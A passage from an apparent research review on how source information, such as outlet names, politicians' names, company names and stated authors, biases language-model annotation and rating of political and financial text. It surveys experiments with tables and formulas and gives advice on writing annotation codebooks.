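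| What GPT-4o received | YouTube videos | Ad Fontes articles | AllSides articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Source only | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and source | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Title only, with 12 labelled examples | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| Title and source, with 12 labelled examples | 74% | 87% | 87% |

Adding the source to the title raised accuracy considerably for news articles. For YouTube videos, it helped only when GPT-4o also had labelled examples, perhaps because many of the channels are obscure. In a separate sample of political videos from well-known news channels, adding the channel's name raised the share of liberal videos that GPT-4o labelled correctly from 54% to 70%. For political videos from influencers and other non-news channels, adding the name changed little.

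Higher accuracy does not always mean that a model has read the text better. In the AllSides column, GPT-4o did best when it saw no title at all. The correct label in that collection nearly always matches the outlet's reputation, so an annotator who has read only the name "Fox News" can score almost perfectly. The YouTube labels describe each video's audience, because they are based on the politics of the Twitter users who shared it. A channel's name can therefore help predict the label even if the video itself is neutral.

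Individual titles show more clearly what the source contributed. GPT-4o labelled "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" liberal, then changed the label to conservative when told that the video came from Newsmax, a conservative outlet. Haroon and colleagues report that the new label fitted the video's content, so the source had helped to resolve an ambiguous title. GPT-4o also changed the label of an interview titled "Transgender Clinical Psychologist on people de-transitioning" from neutral to conservative because it came from Newsmax. The title has no visible lean, but the subject is contested and the guess about the interview is reasonable. The same change from neutral to conservative is harder to defend for "The yule log Christmas tradition", from Fox News. The researchers had told the model to label titles without ideological content neutral and to use the source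 as additional context, and it seems to have prioritised the second instruction.

Knowing the source is most likely to mislead a model when an outlet departs from its usual political position. The YouTube test set contained 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative channels. GPT-4o labelled about 45% of them correctly from the title alone, but none when it was also given the channel's name.

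Using even an accurate prior will cause some errors of this kind. But GPT-4o labelled nine or ten of these titles correctly without the channel's name and got all of them wrong with it. That looks like too much weight on the source, although 21 videos is a very small sample and a correct label from a title may have been luck. For the 40 neutral or conservative videos from liberal channels, accuracy was 63% without the name and 66% with it. The liberal sources include the Associated Press and ABC News, whose partisan reputations are mild, so the names may have had less effect. A researcher who used the labels made with channel names would have concluded that conservative channels never publish anything other than conservative videos.

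### When the topic decides the label

A model can also fall back on outside knowledge about an article's topic. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that uses GPT-4o to label the daily output of ten large news publishers. The labels include each article's political lean, on a five-step scale from Democrat to Republican. When the team asked the model to explain its labels, it tied climate change and women's healthcare to the Democrats, and immigration and crime to the Republicans, whatever the article argued.

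The association between topic and party is accurate enough, since American parties do emphasise different issues. It would have helped in the tweet experiment, because a politician who keeps bringing up border security is probably a Republican. But an article about immigration may argue for more of it, and a model that relies on outside knowledge about the topic instead of reading the text will miss that.

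Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, and their evidence is the model's own explanations, which may not match how it reached the labels. Their definition of lean may also contribute to the problem, because it covers alignment with a party's "viewpoints, policies, or concerns", and an article about crime arguably addresses a Republican concern even if it argues against Republican policy.

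They reply that differences between articles about the same event remain informative, which is correct. If the topic of crime moves every article one step towards "Republican", the difference between two crime stories stays the same. But the shift still affects a publisher's overall average, because an outlet that runs more crime stories will look more Republican even if it writes them neutrally. The website already measures the choice of topics separately, so that choice would count twice.

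Human checking may not catch the error either. The project's annotators judge whether the model's label is reasonable instead of labelling the article independently. Someone who also thinks of crime as a Republican issue could easily approve a "Republican" label on a crime story without noticing that the article argues the opposite.

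## Different politicians' names in the same sentence

Knowing which channel made a video can help an annotator judge its politics. A politician's name is less obviously useful for judging the sentiment of "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", because the sentence is favourable to X whoever X is. An annotator who labels it positive for one politician and neutral for another is relying on something other than the wording.

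Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, used this idea in a large experiment. The task is to decide whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral towards a particular person in it. They took 450 sentences from European news reports, 150 for each label, and put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models then labelled the sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

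### Sentences that fit any name

The team first rejected sentences that still identified the original politician without the name. One described Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats, which no foreign politician could have held, and another called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund. They kept a sentence about countries protesting "under Dominique Strauss-Kahn" because it mentioned no particular office or event. They wrote a male and a female version of each sentence, and native speakers checked the machine translations.

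If a sentence makes sense with any politician's name and its wording alone determines its tone, the correct label is the same for all 1,319 politicians. The warranted shift, which was unknown in the Austrian experiment, is then zero, so the whole cue effect is excess shift.

The selection let through a few sentences in which knowledge of the politician could reasonably affect the reading. According to one accepted sentence, José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the dictator of Uzbekistan will damage the European Union's reputation on human rights. Barroso was president of the European Commission at the time, so if a Chinese or American politician's name replaced his, a careful reader would wonder why the Union's reputation was at stake.

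### What the inconsistency score measures

For each sentence, the team counts how often a model gives each label across all the names and calculates the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are. The inconsistency score is the average entropy over all the sentences:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

inconsistency = average of H over the 450 sentences

Here p is the share of names that receive a given label. Suppose a model labels a sentence negative for 80% of the names and neutral for 20%. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. It would be zero if every name received the same label, and 1.58 bits if the three labels were equally common.

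Entropy does not show which politicians benefit. If 1,000 names, half from the left and half from the right, receive 200 neutral and 800 negative labels, the entropy is 0.72 whether the neutral labels all go to the left, all go to the right, or are split evenly. The team therefore also averages the sentiment for each political group and compares it with the overall average. If negative counts as −1 and neutral as 0, the left averages −0.6 and the right −1 when the left gets all the neutral labels, and both average −0.8 when the neutral labels are split evenly.

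A model with a low inconsistency score can still be a poor annotator. A model that labeled every sentence negative would have an inconsistency score of zero but mislabel two thirds of them, so the team reports accuracy alongside inconsistency.

### The pattern across politicians, languages and models

Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the labels were more favourable to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than to those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

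Larger models were more accurate but also had stronger political patterns. In Arabic, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did not significantly penalize far-right politicians, but the 70-billion version did. The large Qwen model's labels also agreed more across languages than the small one's. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Canada, was an exception to the language pattern because it also showed clear effects in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Its developers relied heavily on text translated from English and other widely used languages, which may have carried the associations across. The suspected cause of the whole pattern is training data, which this experiment did not vary.

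### What happened with invented names

As a control, the team had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matched to their gender, birth year and country. The models then labelled the same sentences, with the invented names replacing the real ones. Inconsistency fell, the political pattern largely disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most combinations of model and language. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the team's institute, CEA-List, reports that bias fell by about half without a loss of performance.

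The gain in accuracy is the most important result for telling bias from use of context, because it means the real names caused slightly more errors than they prevented. If the models had been using information about real politicians to interpret the sentences better, they should have been less accurate without the real names.

The result is limited because putting every name into every sentence, like shuffling the party labels in Austria, removes any benefit from guessing by name. In real newspapers such guesses might improve accuracy, since European papers presumably write more critical sentences about Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, than about Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. A fairer test of everyday accuracy would compare real and invented names only in the sentences where the real names originally appeared.

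Even if guessing from the name improved accuracy in that test, it would be a poor method for most research on the news. Someone who wants to know whether newspapers treat Le Pen harshly cannot use labels that her name has already made more negative. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) runs this risk. It measures the tone of Albanian news with Google's Gemma 4 and cites the remedy of invented names, but its prompts contain the full articles with the real names. Its comparisons of how different outlets cover the same person are fairly safe, because the name should push each outlet's labels in roughly the same direction. A comparison between two people would be much less safe, because their names could push the labels in different directions.

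Scores still differed among the invented names. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01. Russian and other non-Western names scored lower, and "Vladimir" was especially common among the most negative. An invented name therefore still indicates gender and origin. About 90% of the far-right politicians in the sample are men, so gender may explain a little of the far right's lower score with real names.

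### Politics or personal reputation?

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The control does not establish this, because replacing a politician's name with an invented one removes all of the model's associations with that person, including fame, criminal convictions and wars as well as party.

The scores for individuals suggest that reputation matters a great deal. Adolf Hitler has the lowest score, at −0.81. Joseph Stalin, from the other end of the political spectrum, scores −0.34, lower than Le Pen (−0.28) and Donald Trump (−0.23). The highest scores belong to Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, and John F. Kennedy. The sample favours people whom the news mentions often, so we can infer little from it about how models treat obscure members of parliament.

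Three comparisons could separate these explanations. A researcher could introduce an invented politician as a member of a real party to test the effect of party without a personal history. Comparing members of the same party who differ in fame or scandal would test the effect of personal history. Using the names of well-known people outside politics would show how much of the effect comes from fame alone.

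*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a later audit by part of the same team, covers more tasks and models. It uses the names of 984 politicians, along with countries and companies, and includes 1.9 billion data points from 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task and was instructed to make the wording determine the label. In one sentence, X's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", so X should be labelled not credible whether X is Sweden or Algeria. For the base version of the large Llama 3 model, scores from such synthetic sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with scores from real text.

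The audit replaces entropy with a score that has a direction. The team gives favourable labels a higher value than unfavourable ones, and uses the model's probability for each label to calculate an average value for the name. Then, for each sentence,

score = (value for this name − average over all names) ÷ standard deviation over all names

The final score is the average over sentences. Politicians of the left and centre averaged +0.040 and those of the right and far right −0.052, a gap of about 0.09. Individual politicians differed far more. Trump scored −0.87 and Silvio Berlusconi −0.63, while Ardern scored +0.55 and Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison, +0.50. This again suggests that the differences come mainly from personal reputation.

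The associations also depend on the question. Far-right politicians did slightly better than others when the task concerned leadership. Israel scored above average on three tasks but −0.43 on violations of international law. This pattern looks more like a collection of specific beliefs than a general like or dislike, which would not produce it. Some of these beliefs may be accurate, and the team concedes that the scores may reflect "world-knowledge-like priors". But even an accurate belief should not affect the label when the sentence alone is enough to determine it.

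The formula makes the audit's comparisons between models harder to interpret, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the names the same spread in every sentence, however little they affect the model. Suppose one model lowers Trump's value by a thousandth in every sentence, and this is always the largest change for any name. In another model, the names change the values by large amounts, but their order varies from sentence to sentence. Trump gets a more extreme score from the first model, although his name may never change a label there. The score therefore measures how consistently a model ranks the names, and is a poor guide to how many labels it gets wrong.

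This means that two of the audit's findings could reflect differences in consistency: that larger models are more biased, and that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduces bias. The finding on size has better support because the 2025 experiment, which averaged the labels themselves, also found stronger patterns in larger models.

### Outlet names on unchanged articles

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, kept whole news articles unchanged and varied the outlet named as the publisher. The models labelled each article left, centre or right, once without a source and once under each of nine names, including The Guardian, the BBC and Fox News. All six main models tended to move their labels towards the outlet's political reputation. The labels moved most for articles without a strong slant of their own, as Bayes' rule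 would suggest.

Some of these shifts may have made the labels more accurate, since most of the articles came from AllSides, where an article's label usually matches its outlet's reputation. But a researcher who wants to know how slanted an article is has little reason to judge it by the outlet's name when the full text is available.

Park and Kim created fictitious outlets with names that sounded left-wing or right-wing, and most of these names also moved the labels. For the large Qwen model, the right-wing names that GPT-4.1 had invented moved labels to the right by an average of 0.36 on a scale where left is −1 and right is +1. These names were meant to sound political, whereas GPT-4 had created the invented politicians from gender, age and country alone. A replacement name is therefore neutral only if it has no political associations.

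Park and Kim combine two measures into one score. One is the average size of the shifts (S), and the other is how often their direction matches the outlet's reputation (D):

combined score = √((S² + D²) ÷ 2)

For centrist outlets, a small shift counts as a match. A model whose output never changes with the outlet name therefore gets S = 0 but D = 1/3, because it matches for one of the three groups of outlets. Its combined score is about 0.24 instead of zero.

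The combined score is also misleading about their proposed remedy, in which GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrites the prompt to lower the score. With the rewritten prompt, the large Qwen model's labels still moved almost as much as before, but no longer in the direction of the outlet's reputation. The size of the shifts fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, while the combined score fell from 0.529 to 0.279, and Park and Kim conclude that the model had become insensitive to outlet names. The same prompt worked better on Google's Gemma 2, where the size of the shifts fell from 0.479 to 0.178.

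Park and Kim also found larger effects in post-trained models, whereas the 2026 audit found smaller ones. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, and only Park and Kim's score includes the size of the label changes. The results therefore do not directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about post-training.

### Company names in financial news

Finance researchers have the same problem with company names, but they can check the labels against share prices. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's stock. They simulated buying the stock after good news and betting against it after bad news. In a second version, they replaced the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah".

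A company's name could affect the result in two ways. If the headline dates from the model's training period, the model may have learned what the stock did next, which should raise the simulated profits. The model's general knowledge of the company may also interfere with its reading of the headline, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

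| Headlines | Period | Real names | Names replaced | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Within training data | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within training data | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After training data | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training data | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Within the training period, any next-day prices in the model's training data could only have helped the version with real names, but that version still earned less. Glasserman and Lin infer that distraction outweighed any such advantage. For example, GPT-3.5 rated a headline about Pfizer agreeing to buy Allergan as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when "Blahblahblah" replaced Allergan's name. Allergan's stock rose 6% at first, and the deal collapsed months later. The first rating may have reflected training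 data about the collapse, which didn't help in judging the headline.

The evidence is weaker for headlines from after the training period. Replacing names seemed to help with the Reuters headlines and hurt with the other collection, but neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Reuters headlines are about large companies, which GPT-3.5's training data probably covered more extensively.

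*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) measured how often a company's name changes the label. Seven models rated passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name in the instructions. Among the six models that answered nearly every time, the share of ratings that changed ranged from about 12% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all the changes were by one point, and some may come from slight differences in wording between the two prompts.

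More recent work shows that removing names can also make predictions worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the chance of a credit-rating downgrade. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimate from the original text was associated with a 6.1-point rise in the actual chance of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for two anonymised versions. Using the original text also led to better predictions of stock returns from news headlines, the task on which Glasserman and Lin had found that hiding names helped.

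Unlike the other team, Wu and colleagues also masked numbers, dates and places. When they kept the numbers and dates but masked everything else, the figure recovered to 5.8 points, so the missing names explain at most a small part of the loss in that comparison. Keeping only the names of people and organisations also brought it back to 5.8, which suggests names can make up for much of the missing detail. Simple masking did not reliably hide the companies, since GPT-4o mini could still identify 67% of them.

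Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Forecasting a downgrade therefore requires knowing which company it is, but labeling the tone of the announcement does not.

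## The same argument attributed to different sources

Researchers also use language models to rate texts, for example on how convincing an argument is. It is harder to decide whether the author's identity should affect such a rating than whether it should affect a label for tone, because a reader may reasonably consider who made a layoff announcement when deciding whether to believe it.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, Science Advances) measured how much the stated author of a text affects a model's agreement with it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no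 author. The other nine attributed the statement to an unspecified language model, one of the four models, "a person", or a person from France, China or the United States. The models rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 1, but did not rate how well it was argued or identify its position.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular idea that models from different countries have rival ideologies. Their procedure made high agreement likely, however, because they asked each model to write what it thought was "the right position to hold", and models with similar views will write similar statements and agree with them. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, on which DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement averaged 92% for its own statements and 56%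 for Grok 2's.

### "A person from China"

Compared with the blind condition, average agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". It fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the falls were 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall was not statistically significant.

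Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. A model that simply marked down Chinese authors should do so on every topic, but DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza. The average fall across Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza was 24.4 points, so agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51. Taiwan and Ukraine therefore account for about half of the model's overall fall, despite being just two of the 24 topics. Germani and Spitale found no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics. On healthcare, attributing the argument to an American author lowered agreement, especially for Grok 2.

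One statement, written by Grok 2, called for recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the first score was about the argument's coherence, while for the second it was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 similarly lowered its score for a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. Plenty of Americans want such a system, so nationality was again a poor guide to what the author might think.

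Germani and Spitale suggest that a model associates people with their government's view and then rates the statement from that supposed point of view. They do not believe that the models are hostile to Chinese people. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reads the Taiwan example similarly, as a judgment about whether the position fits the source. On this reading, though, the model lowers the score because it treats the combination of author and opinion as implausible, rather than answering as the author supposedly would.

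A third explanation, which applies only to DeepSeek Reasoner, is that post-training may have taught the model not to contradict the Chinese government, and a mention of anything Chinese may trigger this behavior. The model gave one of Grok 2's statements on Taiwan 50% in the blind condition, but gave a very similar one 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek Reasoner itself as the author. Its written reasoning for the second rating weighed the quality of the argument against the official Chinese position. Germani and Spitale also mention post-training as a possible cause, though this version of it could not explain Grok 2's rating of American healthcare.

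The change in the Taiwan rating is an excess shift under all three explanations, because the model was rating how far it agreed that the world should recognise Taiwan, and the author's nationality has no bearing on that. The result is less informative about ordinary stance labelling, since a model can disagree completely with a statement and still correctly label it as supporting independence.

### Two sources and two texts

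Loi's own evidence began with an exploratory audit of 26 conversations. An auditing model prompted Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to rate the strength of a short policy argument from 0 to 1, usually once without a source and then under six attributions. A surprising source lowered Sonnet 4's rating in one conversation and raised it in another. In the first, the rating of an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, fell from 0.65 without a source to 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats. It fell because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's support for public spending. In the second, the rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. Sonnet 4's explanation was that the economic situation must be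 serious if even Lindner supported reform.

Sonnet 4 also described good practice in contradictory ways. At the end of one conversation, in which its ratings had not changed, it wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it. At the end of another, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40, it stressed how important the source is when analysing policy positions.

The audit cannot measure the effect of a source, because each rating came after earlier ratings in the same conversation and may have been influenced by them. An earlier version of Loi's paper said that the model's context was reset between ratings. The logs showed this was wrong, and Loi withdrew the estimates of effect size.

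Loi then ran a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), in which each rating came from a separate request. Its six texts were opposing pairs on American AI policy, the German debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. It collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and Jev, an evaluation system with its own scoring rubric. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group.

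| Text | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

A simple model of a rating shows why Loi needed both texts:

rating = quality of the text + standing of the source + fit between text and source

interaction = (gap between the sources on text 1) − (gap between the sources on text 2)

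Each gap compares two ratings of the same text, so the quality of the text cancels out. If the model likes one source better than the other by a fixed amount, that amount appears in both gaps and cancels out in the subtraction. The interaction can therefore come only from the last term, the part of the rating that depends on the combination of text and source. For these four ratings it is −0.301. (Loi used unrounded averages, so the last digits differ slightly from a calculation with the figures in the table.)

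Neither a uniform bias against CODEPINK nor a weaker national-security argument explains GPT-6 Sol's ratings on its own. If the model had taken 0.281 off every CODEPINK rating, CODEPINK's civil-rights argument would have scored about 0.44, but it scored 0.742. If the national-security argument had simply been worse, both sources would have scored lower on it than on the civil-rights argument by the same amount, but CODEPINK's score was 0.383 lower and the College Republicans' only 0.082 lower.

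Loi limits this conclusion to the reported scale, because a dislike might be constant in another unit, such as the odds used in logit models. Changing the unit makes little difference here. If a penalty on the odds lowered the national-security argument from 0.639 to 0.359, the same penalty would lower the civil-rights argument from 0.721 to 0.45, still far below CODEPINK's actual score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded Loi's reference interaction size of 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested, but they may still respond to sources. For example, an evaluator that subtracted 0.3 from its score for everything attributed to CODEPINK would be badly biased, but its interaction would be zero.

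### What the interaction leaves open

In the formula, "fit" covers anything about a source that matters more for one text than for the other. GPT-6 Sol may have treated CODEPINK as an unlikely author of the national-security argument, or as a group with little knowledge of the subject. Loi's study did not vary these possibilities separately, but it did find that a simple rule about political sides does not fully explain the results. Sonnet 4.5 treated the far-right AfD differently from the Junge Liberale, the youth wing of the Free Democrats, even though the study placed both on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

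The study also had no blind condition, so we can't tell whether GPT-6 Sol penalised CODEPINK or rewarded the College Republicans. The whole gap would be a penalty for CODEPINK if the national-security argument scored 0.64 without a named source, and a bonus for the College Republicans if it scored 0.36.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect people's judgments of fallacious arguments. Participants' overall evaluations averaged 3.90 when the label named a human author, 3.14 when it named an AI, and 3.02 when there was no label. The last two averages did not differ significantly, so the gap between the human and AI labels came from a bonus for human authors. Without the unlabelled baseline, that gap would have looked like prejudice against AI. The study concludes that source labels affect people's judgments of fallacies more than they affect language models' judgments.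 In Germani and Spitale's experiment, attribution to an unspecified language model changed average agreement by less than one point in either direction.

The Spanish experiment with simulated voters, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, did include anonymous posts, and it found both kinds of effect. The simulated voters were nearly neutral on average towards anonymous posts about corruption, but rejected them in a majority of responses when the posts carried any party leader's name. On the economy, household costs and immigration, the names of Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by at most 0.07, while that of Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right Vox, lowered it by between 0.10 and 0.19 on each. Abascal's name therefore had a fairly steady negative effect on these three topics, smaller than the effect every name had on corruption, and testing only for an interaction would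 have missed it.

The models' written evaluations offer some clues about what explains the interactions. Loi read the evaluations for five pairs, chosen after the ratings were in. The evaluation of the national-security argument attributed to CODEPINK included doubt that the group had really made it. In several cases, such doubts were among the reasons given for a lower strength score, which suggests that the model did not separate the argument's strength from whether the named source had made it. These reasons may be rationalizations, so they don't establish that the doubt caused the lower score. Jev returned no written reasons.

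GPT-6 Sol's doubt was accurate, because CODEPINK had not made the argument and Loi had assigned the names for the experiment. In a real collection of speeches or posts, the named author usually wrote the text, even when it is surprising. If part of the effect comes from suspicion of false attributions, experiments with invented ones may misestimate its size in real data.

### Should the source count at all?

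According to *AI evaluates texts without bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about their study, Germani and Spitale recommend removing all information about the author from the prompt, or running the prompt with and without it and treating a change in the result as a warning. They also suggest scoring texts on fixed criteria (evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments) and having a person review the results.

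This advice suits arguments that readers can check. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, and Loi agrees that the source should not matter in such cases. Loi's objection concerns testimony, which readers cannot check and have to take partly on trust. If a report says "our inspectors found no violations", a rating that ignores who employed the inspectors leaves out relevant evidence.

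The effect of a source on the strength of evidence is clearest when people speak against their own interests. Suppose a tobacco executive says that smoking causes a certain disease. The executive might say this 20% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false, so the statement multiplies the odds that it is true by 20. An anti-smoking campaigner might say it 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false, which multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The same statement is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from the executive.

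Loi thinks a source deserves this extra credit only if the source really made the statement, the statement put the source at a real disadvantage that bears on the source's reliability, and the reader knows enough about the circumstances to judge that disadvantage. A speaker may also admit a small weakness to seem honest, but Loi does not think a persuasive motive always cancels the credit.

The first condition clarifies how a model should treat an implausible attribution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone invented the executive's statement, and that such a person would have written it 10% of the time whether or not it was true. The multiplier then falls from 20 to about 2.7. As doubt grows, it approaches 1, which leaves the reader's odds unchanged. It falls below 1 only if people who invent quotations prefer false claims. So doubt about an attribution is a good reason not to give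 a text extra credit for a surprising source, but it is usually no reason to rate the text below its anonymous version, as Sonnet 4 did with the argument attributed to Esken.

The calculation concerns whether a claim is true, not whether the argument for it is good. Loi therefore wants an evaluator to assess three things separately: whether the source made the statement, how credible the source is on the subject, and how good the argument's reasoning and evidence are. The source's credibility may affect confidence in a premise that readers cannot check, but the evaluator should say so openly.

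Loi argues that no fixed set of rules could cover every case, because what a source stands to lose by departing from its expected position varies between institutions and situations. Loi therefore recommends that evaluators reason about each source in context, and accepts that two systems following the same principles may reach different conclusions. Such disagreement might be tolerable in a chatbot that discusses the news, but it is a serious drawback in annotation, where another team should be able to apply the same codebook and get much the same labels. Fixed rules are also more practical in annotation, because a project usually covers a known list of parties or outlets and the researchers can look up each one's record in advance.

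### What this means for annotation instructions

Researchers who want to measure an argument's strength should follow Germani and Spitale and hide its source. The codebook also needs a rule for factual claims that the annotator cannot check, such as marking them unverified. Otherwise the annotator has to guess how credible they are.

If the research question is whether readers should trust a text, the annotator needs to know the source and should record Loi's three assessments in separate fields. An annotator who finds CODEPINK's national-security argument surprising can then record doubt about the attribution without lowering the score for strength. If the researchers have already confirmed who wrote each text, they should say so in the instructions and omit the question about authenticity, so that the annotator has no reason to mark down a text just because its author is surprising.

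Loi also requires expectations about a source to come from its documented positions and commitments, not stereotypes. A researcher can summarise a party's votes and manifestos for the annotator, but there is no such record for "a person from China", and nationality alone is weak evidence of what somebody thinks about Taiwan.

Stance labels, like those in the Austrian experiment, need a different rule because the annotator is not deciding whether to believe the party. The rule in the codebook can be that clear wording determines the label, even when it contradicts everything the party has said before.

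Separate fields may not be enough if a model fills them all in at once, because the prompt still includes the source when the model scores the argument. It is safer to get the strength score from a request that leaves out the source, and to ask about the source in a second request. Researchers who need to keep everything in one prompt can test it with Loi's crossed design. If the fields work as intended, the interaction should be close to zero for strength but may remain large for authenticity, since CODEPINK is less likely than the College Republicans to make an argument based on national security.

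## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

The experiments so far changed the prompt but not the model. Replacing CODEPINK's name with College Republicans can show that the name affects a rating, but not how the model came to treat the two names differently, because both ratings come from a model with the same training.

Comparing finished models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in too many ways at once. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, the region where a company builds a model affects the choice of training text, the languages the model has to support and the moderation rules for its answers. If a Chinese and an American model disagree about Taiwan, any of these could be the reason.

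To show that training text causes a bias, a researcher has to train copies of one model on different text and keep everything else the same. Any differences between the copies that are larger than chance would produce then come from the text. To find out whether the copies learned something accurate, the researcher also needs a task with known answers, which shows whether the added text makes the labels better or worse.

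### Left-wing and right-wing copies of one model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six collections of text of about the same size: news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They also removed text that a classifier marked as hateful, to keep the collections partisan but not openly abusive.

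The team used the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements, to see whether the models' political leanings had changed. It scores economic and social issues separately, each from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian). RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing answers, so the team had it complete the sentence "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

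Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not drive the scores to the extremes. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. (These averages seem to let opposite shifts cancel, because one shift of 6.00 among three Reddit collections would otherwise bring the average to at least 2.00.)

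The team then trained the original RoBERTa and its four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. The original had a balanced accuracy of 88.7 on hate speech and 88.8 on misinformation. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two categories in each task, so that the more common one doesn't dominate. The table gives the results for the partisan versions, with separate scores for hate speech against five of the ten targeted groups.

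| Extra pretraining | Hate speech, all | Misinformation, all | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

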